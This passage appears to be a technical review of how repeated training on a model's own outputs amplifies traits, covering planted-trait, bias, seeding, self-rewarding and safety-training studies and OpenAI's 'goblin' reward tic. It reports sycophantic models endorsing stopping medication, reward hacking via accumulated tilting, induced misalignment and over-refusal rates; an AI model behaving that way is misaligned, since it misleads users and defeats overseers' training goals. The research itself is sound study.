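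The results for language depended on how the model generated text. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, complete sentences for 13 rounds, restarting from the original weights each time. With sampling, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which always prefers probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search, so beam search can also suppress a trait.

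Most alignment data comes from sampling, but developers often lower the temperature, which makes probable tokens more probable. A temperature of $T$ raises the odds between two tokens to the power $1/T$. At $T = 0.7$, odds of two to one become 2.7 to one. If each new model learned the resulting odds perfectly and was sampled at the same temperature, they would reach 4.1 to one after a second round and 7.5 to one after a third. A minority answer could therefore become rarer each round even if no judge rejected it.

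### Seven planted traits

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studies training loops that are closer to alignment training. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) The researchers first instilled a trait in a model with a small set of examples written by a language model. This seed model then wrote the data for the first round, and each later model wrote the data for the next round.

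The experiments covered seven traits and three training methods. The traits were a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and misalignment induced with examples of risky financial advice. In SFT, one model answered questions about personal dilemmas and the next model trained on the answers. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one model continued neutral openings into free-form documents and the next trained on those, which resembles how models learn from web text. The third method was DPO.

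GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait in its responses to 12 questions, on a scale from 1 to 100. With $s(M_j)$ as the score after round $j$, a run counted as amplification if

$$\max_{j \geq 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \geq 15$$

One high score in any round from the fourth onwards is enough to meet the threshold, so chance could produce some cases. But a seed model that already scores above 85 can't meet it.

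With SFT and restarted training, traits mostly persisted or faded, and the exceptions depended on tiny differences in the data. The "lucky" trait grew when Roe and colleagues planted it with 24 examples and trained on 30 or 40 new responses per round, but with 26 planted examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger datasets made the bliss trait more stable without making it stronger. Its score hardly changed with 250 or 1,000 responses per round, and in one set of runs it lasted for 20 rounds.

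Roe and colleagues then repeated SFT runs that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. When they kept the original seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again. When they also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 did. The second figure may understate how often the trait grows, because many of the retrained seed models never acquired it. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 planted examples was enough to raise the seed model's score from above 5 to above 40. When a seed model did show hopelessness, the trait grew again in 20 of 30 repeats.

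Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 runs (4.4%). The trait was bliss in five of these runs, pessimism about NVIDIA in five, and misalignment in two. In the clearest examples, a trait grew when the model trained on 30 documents per round but stayed level or faded with 50. These cases were somewhat less fragile than those in SFT, since several persisted when the batch size and learning rate changed.

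### Why continual DPO behaves differently

In their main DPO experiments, Roe and colleagues took the preferred responses from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to imitate users who consistently prefer the newest version. No judge compared individual responses, but this rule favours one direction in every round.

With continual training, the "lucky" and bliss traits grew in most runs, sometimes to an extreme. Cynicism about human nature grew moderately, and misalignment hardly at all. The growth occurred across a wide range of settings, and also when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds back. With restarted training, the traits mostly stayed level. The exception was runs that combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset per round, where the scores rose but stopped rising after the second round.

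A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let $a_j$ be the strength of the trait after round $j$, measured from its level in the original model. The preferred and rejected responses then differ by $a_j$, and suppose one round of DPO moves the model by a fraction $s$ of that difference. The next level is

$$a_{j+1} = a_j + s\,a_j = (1+s)\,a_j \quad\text{(continual)}, \qquad a_{j+1} = s\,a_j \quad\text{(restarted)}$$

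With $s = 0.5$, four rounds of continual training multiply the trait by about five, while four rounds of restarted training reduce it to a sixteenth. Restarted training amplifies the trait only if $s$ is greater than one, so that each round produces a model with more of the trait than the model it learns from, which may explain why the exception needed such strong training.

Roe and colleagues attribute the risk mainly to continual training, but their other experiments suggest that continual training isn't enough. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct continually on its own documents, they found no amplification. When they repeated SFT runs on hopelessness with the original seed models, the trait grew again in 16 of 30 continual runs and in 20 of 30 restarted runs. The reliable growth required both continual training and a rule that pushed each model away from the original.

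Amplification usually made the text worse. In one SFT run, the "lucky" model reached nearly the maximum score by answering mostly with strings of emojis. Models with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies or single tokens. Under continual DPO, coherence scores usually stayed high, but the average sentence became very short. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of quality as a natural safeguard because developers would notice a broken model.

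Sycophancy is a worrying exception. Models with amplified sycophancy relied on stock praise but remained fluent, and they endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A developer who checked only whether the text made sense could miss the sycophancy.

The experiments used at most about a thousand examples per round, single-question conversations, and models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The DPO results also assume that users always prefer the newest model, but real users may stop preferring it once a trait becomes irritating.

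### Gender bias in a small model

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, report a less reassuring result. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, then ran five rounds of training on text the model generated. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, so about half of the text was still human-written. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

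To measure bias, they gave the model a separate set of human biographies and had it choose between two professions for each. For each profession, they calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, in percentage points. The bias gap is the root mean square of these differences. They tracked general ability with MMLU, a knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

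Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before ability falls. The table shows their results for continual training and for a control that kept training on the human biographies.

| Round | MMLU, continued openings | Bias gap, continued openings | MMLU, whole biographies | Bias gap, whole biographies | MMLU, human text only | Bias gap, human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 |
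| 1 | 42.0% | 15.8 | 40.6% | 16.4 | 40.3% | 12.6 |
| 2 | 39.5% | 15.4 | 38.8% | 18.8 | 38.2% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 35.5% | 15.9 | 29.2% | 15.6 | 36.3% | 12.4 |
| 4 | 33.8% | 20.4 | 26.9% | 13.9 | 34.6% | 12.6 |
| 5 | 32.1% | 19.4 | 24.6% | 13.5 | – | – |

The first round fits their conclusion, at least for continued openings, where the gap grew by nearly three points and MMLU barely changed. The later rounds do not fit it, because performance was not stable. Between rounds 1 and 3, the gap stayed level while MMLU fell by more than six points, and the largest jump in bias came only after round 3. By round 5, the model had lost more than half of its margin over guessing.

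When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting value, while its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. The later fall in the gap probably doesn't mean that the model became fairer. As a model gets worse at telling professions apart, there is less room for its accuracy to differ between groups, and this model's accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80% to 72% over the five rounds.

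Proskurina and colleagues also point out that while bias grew, perplexity improved, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 with continued openings. But they measured perplexity on each round's training data, so the drop shows that the training text became easier for the model to predict and is not evidence that the model became better at modelling human writing.

The control provides the strongest evidence. After four more rounds of training on human text, MMLU had fallen almost as far as with continued openings, so most of that loss came from repeated training on biographies, whoever wrote them. But the bias gap stayed between 11 and 13 points in the control, so something about the generated text seems to have widened the gap with continued openings.

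It is less clear that the model's stereotypes became stronger. With continued openings, the model was worse at recognising male nurses than female ones, and this gap grew from 9 to 43 points. The gap against female attorneys grew from 21 to 49. Both changes fit familiar stereotypes. But for people who work as models, the gap went from 7 points in men's favour to 21 in women's favour by round 4, then to 24 in men's favour in round 5. The overall measure squares each gap, so erratic changes like these also raise it.

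Other tests of gender bias gave conflicting results. With continued openings, the score on the SoFA benchmark doubled. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of sentence pairs where the model found the stereotyped version more likely rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round, then fell to 55.6% by the fifth.

Restarted training preserved ability better than it limited bias. After five rounds, the MMLU score was still 39.1% with continued openings and 37.3% with whole biographies, while the bias gaps were 17.9 and 18.9 points. With whole biographies, the gap peaked higher than under continual training (19.7 against 18.8 points), so the claim that restarting reduces bias holds only for continued openings. Both methods start from the model trained on human text, so their first-round results should be almost the same, but with continued openings the first-round gaps differed by 1.7 points. Some of the smaller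 differences may therefore be due to variation between runs.

### When the random numbers repeat

Some apparent collapse comes from the random seeds used in sampling, not from what the model learned from people. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, trained StableLM-2-1.6B for three rounds on its own continuations of Wikipedia passages, restarting from the original weights each time. They measured diversity as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. It fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in one run, but was still 0.95 in another that differed only in the random seed the sampling program used in each round.

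The program, vLLM, chooses each token by drawing a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picking the token with the largest ratio of probability to random number. For a single request this is ordinary sampling. But if a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every request receives the same random numbers at the same position. A token with probability $p$ and random number $x$ is then chosen in a share

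$$w = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

of the requests where it has that probability. If $p = 0.1$ and $x = 0.05$, the share is 64%, more than six times what the model intended. Suppose training on that text raises $p$ to 0.3. If the next round reuses the seed, the same token appears in 89% of those requests.

The rapid loss needed a seed that the whole batch shared and that returned every round. These are the diversity scores for StableLM-2-1.6B after three rounds:

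| Seed | New every round | Reused every round |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch | 0.955 | 0.152 |
| A separate one for each request | 0.999 | 0.998 |

When Liu and Han reused a shared seed, diversity fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 in seven of the eight models they tested. Training also built the repeated phrases into the weights. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed after three such rounds, diversity recovered to 0.82, but the dominant phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts. They found the same seeding pattern in a published model-collapse experiment by Kazdan and colleagues (2025), where three-quarters of the texts released for one round were copies that each occurred 54 to 60 times. They did not test how much this affected that experiment's conclusions.

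If a developer uses the same seed for every request to make the results reproducible, a stock phrase could spread through thousands of refusals in the alignment data. Using a separate seed for each request prevents this and still lets the developer reproduce the random numbers, although vLLM's output may differ slightly between runs even with the same seed.

Using separate seeds did not remove every problem. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, with perplexity increases ranging from a third to roughly a doubling. The other three became incoherent within three rounds. Granite-3.3-2B produced long runs of symbols in 93% of its texts, but its diversity score stayed close to 1 because the runs differed from one another. A diversity score alone is therefore not enough to establish that a loop is healthy.

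Lowering the temperature also reduced diversity. With separate seeds, the diversity score for StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 0.991 to 0.916 over six rounds at a temperature of 0.7, but stayed at 0.999 for five rounds at 1.0. The decline is consistent with each round making common wording slightly more common. The shared seed had little effect at the lower temperature.

### Why the results differ

The same small model of copying can account for many of these results. Suppose training closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between the starting model and its data, and also distorts the trait by a constant amount $d$. If $b_t$ is the strength of the trait after round $t$ and $b_{\text{start}}$ is its strength in the weights that the round begins from, then

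$$b_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,b_{\text{start}} + \eta\,b_t + d$$

Under restarted training, $b_{\text{start}}$ is always $b_0$, the level in the original model. For $\eta$ below one, the trait settles at $b_0 + d/(1-\eta)$, so the original weights limit its growth, as human labels do in the bound of Taori and Hashimoto. Under continual training, $b_{\text{start}}$ equals $b_t$, so the formula reduces to $b_{t+1} = b_t + d$. A consistent distortion then accumulates without limit, at least until the text breaks down.

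The kind of trait matters because it determines $b_0$. Roe and colleagues planted traits that their original models barely had, so every restart pulled the trait back towards zero. If $d$ is zero and $\eta$ is 0.5, a planted trait loses half its strength each round. More data brings $\eta$ closer to one, which would explain why bliss persisted with 250 responses or more. Gender bias was already in the model that Proskurina and colleagues began with, so restarting from that model can't remove it. With restarts, their bias gap rose in the first round and then mostly stayed between 17 and 20 points, roughly as the formula predicts for a small positive $d$.

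Starting weights make little difference when $d$ is close to zero. In Liu and Han's experiment with separate seeds, continual and restarted training of StableLM-2-1.6B gave the same diversity and perplexity after three rounds, and the continual version's results did not change over two more. Continual training on documents in Roe and colleagues' study also produced no amplification. DPO differs because its distortion is not constant. As the model moves further from the original, the difference between preferred and rejected responses grows, and so does the size of the next step.

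There is little evidence that model size explains the contrast between the studies of gender bias and planted traits. Roe and colleagues saw the same fragile pattern in models with four billion and 70 billion parameters. Taori and Hashimoto found the same contrast between sampling and beam search in larger versions of GPT-2. But nobody has run the biography experiment on a large model, so a half-billion-parameter model may still be unusually easy to damage.

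The studies differ in their measures at least as much as in their models. Proskurina and colleagues reported a collapse in fairness after the bias gap rose six points, while Roe and colleagues ignored any increase below 15 points on their own scale. The two scales aren't comparable, but the 15-point threshold could hide a drift of two points per round for seven rounds, which totals 14 points. A judge that scores the overall tone of 12 answers would also miss differences in how a model treats men and women if its tone were the same for both.

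## Repeated training on a model's own judgements

If a judge in the training loop scores answers higher when they have some feature, training strengthens that feature, and the next round starts from a model that already has more of it. Training a model to copy its own outputs without a judge doesn't push it in a particular direction like this. The same process that lets these loops improve a model can also strengthen a verbal tic if the judge scores it highly.

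### How a preference compounds

Suppose each round looks for the new model $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the judge's reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the previous round's model. The second term penalizes moving away from that model. The DPO loss comes from the same objective, with the same $\beta$.

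To find the best new model, define

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the new model. It is zero when $p = p^*$ and negative otherwise, so $p^*$ is the best choice. The new probability of a response is therefore proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove this standard result under general conditions.

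If every response with a certain trait earns $\Delta$ more reward than every response without it, $Z(x)$ cancels from the odds:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = e^{\Delta/\beta} \times \text{odds}_{\text{old}}$$

When each round uses the latest model as its reference, the odds that a response has a given trait after $k$ rounds are $m^k$ times the original odds, where $m = e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The table shows this growth for a trait that starts in 2% of responses, with $m = 1.5$.

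| Rounds | Each round continues from the previous model | Each round restarts from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 3.0% |
| 15 | 89.9% | 3.0% |

In the last column, the original model is also the reference and the judge's preference stays the same, so every round repeats the first. This fits the DPO experiments of Roe and colleagues, where traits grew under continual training but mostly stayed level when training used restarts.

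The early growth is easy to miss because, with 1,000 test responses from each model, the rise from 2% to 3% is only about 1.4 standard errors. By the tenth round, the trait's frequency is rising by ten percentage points per round.

The judge's preference can be weak. If the judge picks the trait in a share $q$ of the pairs that differ in it, a DPO model that fitted these labels perfectly would multiply the trait's odds by $(q/(1-q))^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the judge must pick the trait 60% of the time to produce a factor of 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, 51% is enough. Real training usually stops well short of a perfect fit, so growth should be slower.

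SFT on filtered answers follows a similar rule. If a filter keeps 90% of the answers with a trait and 60% of those without it, the odds of the trait are 1.5 times as high in the training data as in the model's output. A model that copied this data perfectly would have the higher odds even if it started from the original weights, so restarting the weights limits the loop only to the extent that training copies the data imperfectly.

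### What the formula assumes

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same compounding in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. The paper calls this "accumulated tilting" and presents it as a cause of reward hacking, or exploiting an imperfect score. The calculation assumes that the reward never changes and that every round reaches the best possible model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that in practice the change also depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how the reward varies between responses.

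The reward does change when a model judges itself, because each round also alters the judge. If $\Delta_i$ is the judge's preference in round $i$, continual training gives

$$\text{odds}_k = \text{odds}_0 \times e^{(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_k)/\beta}$$

The trait grows faster if the judge's preference for it strengthens, and levels off if that preference fades quickly enough. Restarting no longer guarantees a fixed level of the trait, because the judge in round $k$ may prefer it more strongly than the first judge did.

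A separate reward model can change in a similar way if developers retrain it on the latest language model's answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this as a game between the two models, because the answers rewarded in one round also influence the next round's reward model.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested five rounds of this training. Each round added new preference pairs, retrained the reward model on all the pairs so far, and ran reinforcement learning from the initial model. In the first three rounds, the share of biased responses rose rapidly towards 100%. Restarting from the initial model gave little protection because a single round of training was strong enough to spread the bias.

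The bias grew more slowly in the fourth round and much more slowly in the fifth. By then, nearly all the answers in the new pairs were biased, so few pairs contrasted a biased answer with an unbiased one. If a share $q$ of responses has a trait, two independent responses differ in it with probability $2q(1-q)$. This probability is 50% when half the responses have the trait, but only 4% when 2% or 98% do. The model's win rate also improved less in the fifth round.

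The formula's factor is constant only if reward doesn't vary among responses with the trait or among those without it. Otherwise, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows, whether the trait becomes more or less common depends on which group has the higher average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta = 1$, ordinary answers always earn 1, and flattering answers earn 4 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest. Flattering answers earn only 0.4 on average, but their odds still rise by a factor of 2.3 in the first round, because the few high-scoring ones dominate the average of $e^r$. In the second round the factor is 17, since those high-scoring answers now make up most of the flattery.

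A judge can favour only answers that the model has sampled. A trait present in 2% of responses is missing from a batch of 16 about 72% of the time. Shu and colleagues show that more passes over a fixed set of answers can't make up for answers the model never sampled, whereas drawing new answers from the improved model can. Repeated rounds can therefore bring out good behaviour that was too rare to appear in a single round.

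### Two rounds of self-rewarding

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test of a self-judging loop. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. They kept a grading example only if its scores agreed with human rankings.

The resulting model, M1, wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three separate scores out of five. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the best answer with the worst, and trained M1 on 3,964 such pairs with DPO to produce M2. M2 then wrote and judged answers to produce 6,942 pairs for training M3. A separate, fixed model wrote the prompts. Yuan and colleagues describe this as three iterations, but the first used only the starting data, so the model was trained on its own judgements just twice.

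| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Two rounds of training on its own judgements made the model a better writer and a slightly better judge, without any new grading examples. Its agreement with people rose by three points over those rounds. Most of the improvement in its judging came earlier, from training on the grading examples, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

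The most worrying trend in the table is answer length, which grew by 42% in the first self-judged round and 64% in the second. GPT-4 decided the win rates, and language models often favour long answers, so part of the gain may come from length. SAO's second round later showed a similar pattern. The researchers themselves also preferred the later models in blind comparisons on 50 prompts, which suggests some of the improvement was real.

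Other abilities did not improve. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a science test, and from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off. They ran no safety tests and left open whether repeated training could lead to reward hacking.

### A reward model that labels its own data

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, retrained only the reward model in each loop. They first trained it on 15% of a human preference dataset, then had it score the remaining answers. In the early loops, they kept only the pairs in which the model was confident that one answer was good and the other bad, and retrained it on those pairs. The answers came from existing datasets and did not change.

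The first loop raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The second helped least, and for Llama 2 13B on the UltraFeedback dataset it lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that similar data helps little after several loops and may do harm. In the third loop they switched to pairs that were harder to tell apart, and accuracy rose again. On Anthropic's preference data, Llama 3 8B rose from 56.9% to 68.6% over the whole process, close to the 70.5% it reached with all the human labels.

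Easy pairs probably stop helping because the model already ranks them correctly. It makes its remaining errors with confidence, so a confidence filter doesn't remove them. Huang and colleagues offer a proof that accuracy never falls if the first model does better than chance and its confident labels are right more than half the time. But the drop in the second loop suggests that these conditions are too weak, since labels that are right 60% of the time can still reinforce a model's consistent mistakes.

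This experiment doesn't test the full feedback loop, because Huang and colleagues used the finished reward model to train a language model only once and did not feed that model's answers back into the process.

### Safety gains over three rounds

The main evidence that repeated rounds can improve safety comes from *STAR-S*, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They trained two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models to apply written safety rules before answering. For training, they used 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 1,000 general prompts.

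In each round, the model received the rules and often the start of a flawed chain of thought, which it had to correct. If it still failed to refuse a harmful request, the researchers added a hint that the request was harmful. WildGuard, an outside classifier, removed refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on what was left, and the fine-tuned model wrote the next round's data.

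The jailbreak safety score rose in each of the three rounds for both models, and also when the researchers removed the hints or the flawed reasoning. These are the average scores over six jailbreak tests, with the STAR-S models taken from the second round:

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning with the same rules | STAR-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 21.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 87.4% | 95.8% |

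This result shows that errors need not accumulate, at least over three rounds. It is consistent with the odds formula, because the filter favoured safe answers and their share grew. The weights were reset each round, but the data came from the latest model, so the improvement could carry over through the data.

Several features of STAR-S made harmful drift less likely. The model did not judge its own answers, and a second outside classifier, MD-Judge, graded the tests. The later rounds also reused general examples from the first. Wu and colleagues kept the number of rounds small because they worried about model collapse, so the experiment can't show what would happen after ten rounds.

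Averaged over XSTest and a similar test, over-refusal fell slightly for the DeepSeek model, from 12.9% to 11.6%, but more than doubled for Qwen3-14B, from 6.0% to 14.1%. These figures compare the original models with those from the second round, so they don't show whether over-refusal would keep rising with further rounds.

### When confidence is the reward

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theoretical reason to expect stable improvement. They replace the judge's written rating with the model's own confidence, so the reward for an answer is its log-probability, $r = \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives

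$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Each round makes likely answers more likely, much as a low sampling temperature does. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the odds between two answers. If a model initially gives one of two answers 60% of the time, it will give that answer 96% of the time after three rounds.

Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the failure rate by

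$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples per round and $T$ is the number of rounds. The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the original model's probability for its most likely answer, so it is large when these probabilities are low. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely answers.

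Because $q$ is below one, the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model, but their definitions weaken this claim. Because $c$ also covers the original model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore no larger than the first even after one round, and all further rounds together can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model still worsens the bound through $c$.

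The theorem also assumes that training can reach the ideal model, that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero, and that the penalty for moving away from the previous model is weak. For long answers, $c$ can be tiny. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%.

More importantly, the theorem includes no outside standard of quality. A model counts as a success even if it becomes certain of a wrong answer or gives the same refusal to every prompt. Fu and colleagues describe the process as a safeguard against collapse, but a model that fully succeeded by their measure would always give the same answer to a given prompt. The theory helps explain why such a loop stabilises, but it doesn't show that the resulting answers are good.

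### Bias amplification as iterated learning

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) reach a related result in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* using iterated learning, a theory of how human languages and customs change. A learner studies examples from a predecessor (imitation), applies what it learned to a task (interaction), and produces examples for the next learner (transmission). Over many generations, a slight preference that all the learners share can come to dominate.

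In the theory, each learner has prior beliefs $P_0(h)$ about possible rules $h$, such as "answers should be long". After seeing data $d$, its beliefs become

$$P(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\, P_0(h)$$

where $p(d \mid h)$ is the probability of the data under that rule. Ren and colleagues prove that the chain eventually settles on a rule that is at least locally the most probable under the prior, among the rules that survive the interaction phase. A filter or judge plays the part of that phase by ruling out answers that fail its test.

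The proof assumes that all learners share the same prior, pass on knowledge as examples, and act on their single most probable rule. The last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the prior favours rule A over rule B by 60 to 40, and the data favours B by 55 to 45. The combined odds are then 1.23 to 1 for A. A learner that acts on the most probable rule will choose A every time, while one that chooses in proportion to its beliefs will choose A only 55% of the time. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds on an earlier proof by Griffiths and Kalish that chains of Bayesian learners converge to the prior. The same difference between sampling and always choosing the most probable option appeared in Taori and Hashimoto's work.

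Ren and colleagues tested the theory mainly by passing examples between copies of a model through prompts, without changing its weights. In one task, the model had to work out which objects switch on a light. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which biased the model towards rules where the screen was off. They compared a chain without checks, one in which the model checked each rule against the eight original examples, and one in which an outside program did the checking.

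| Model and measure | No check | Model checks itself | Outside program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (1106 version), original examples explained | 4.8 of 8 | 7.0 of 8 | 7.7 of 8 |
| GPT-3.5 (1106 version), final rules with the planted bias | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, original examples explained | 6.4 of 8 | 7.0 of 8 | 7.5 of 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, final rules with the planted bias | 90% | 60% | 90% |

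The outside check removed most rules that contradicted the examples but left the planted bias in place. The theory predicts this, because rules with and without the bias could both explain all eight examples. Similarly, filtering for correct answers would do little about a habit that appears in both correct and incorrect answers.

In a final experiment, which did change the weights, Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on its own fresh answers, which another language model ranked by helpfulness. Answers grew longer as the win rate rose. When the researchers prompted the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high, but a much stronger instruction made the model less helpful. The judge clearly influenced the growth in length, so this result supports the odds formula at least as well as a theory based on the model's prior.

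Growth in the first few rounds may not last. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own text for ten generations, restarting from the original weights each time. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest sustained the structure, while keeping a random 70% did not. The score measures language structure, not safety, but the result shows that an experiment ending after three rounds can miss a later decline.

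### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a small preference in a reward spread through models in public use. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but the pattern became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

The company traced it to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as ChatGPT produced without it. The instructions explain part of this difference, but training had also encouraged the habit. OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style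 scored the outputs with those words higher.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. It also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs contain the tic, some of these outputs become fine-tuning data, and the next model uses the tic more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused.

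| Link in the account | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of audited datasets | Measured |
| Mentions also rose without the Nerdy instructions | Rates tracked during training | Measured |
| Nerdy training caused that wider rise | The two rates rose in similar proportion | Inferred |
| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words | Search of the data | Measured |
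| Rewarded outputs brought the words into that data and strengthened the habit | Fits the timing and the search results | Inferred |

The 76.2% figure measures how widespread the preference was, not how strong, so it can't provide the factor $m$ in the odds formula. The rates rose similarly in both settings, which supports transfer, but another change in training could have raised both. OpenAI could test the last link by training two models that differ only in whether their fine-tuning data contains the creature words.

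OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used the words less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered them out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

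## What limits the build-up of errors between rounds

OpenAI filtered the creature words out of its training data only after the habit had reached the public. Developers can act earlier by keeping older data in the training set, checking what enters each round and using more than one model. They also need a way to tell when to stop.

### Keeping the original data

In many experiments on model collapse, each round's generated data replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead let the data accumulate, training each model on the original data plus every batch generated so far.

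A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose a model has to learn one number, such as the average length of an answer, by averaging its training data. The original batch gives an estimate with a random error of variance $v$. Each later batch is centred on the latest estimate, $\hat\theta_{i-1}$, and has its own random error $\varepsilon_i$ of the same variance. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after $n$ batches the variance is $nv$. If the batches accumulate, the first $i-1$ of them already average $\hat\theta_{i-1}$, so

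$$\hat\theta_i = \frac{(i-1)\,\hat\theta_{i-1} + (\hat\theta_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i)}{i} = \hat\theta_{i-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_i}{i}$$

The new error in round $i$ counts for only $1/i$ of its size, so it adds $v/i^2$ to the variance, where $v$ is the variance of a single round's error. The sum $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, so the total variance stays below about $1.64v$ however many rounds are run. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same limit for linear regression.

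They also consider a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. Its variance rises by $v/i$ in round $i$, so it grows without limit.

| Batches | Data replaced | All-synthetic but growing | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
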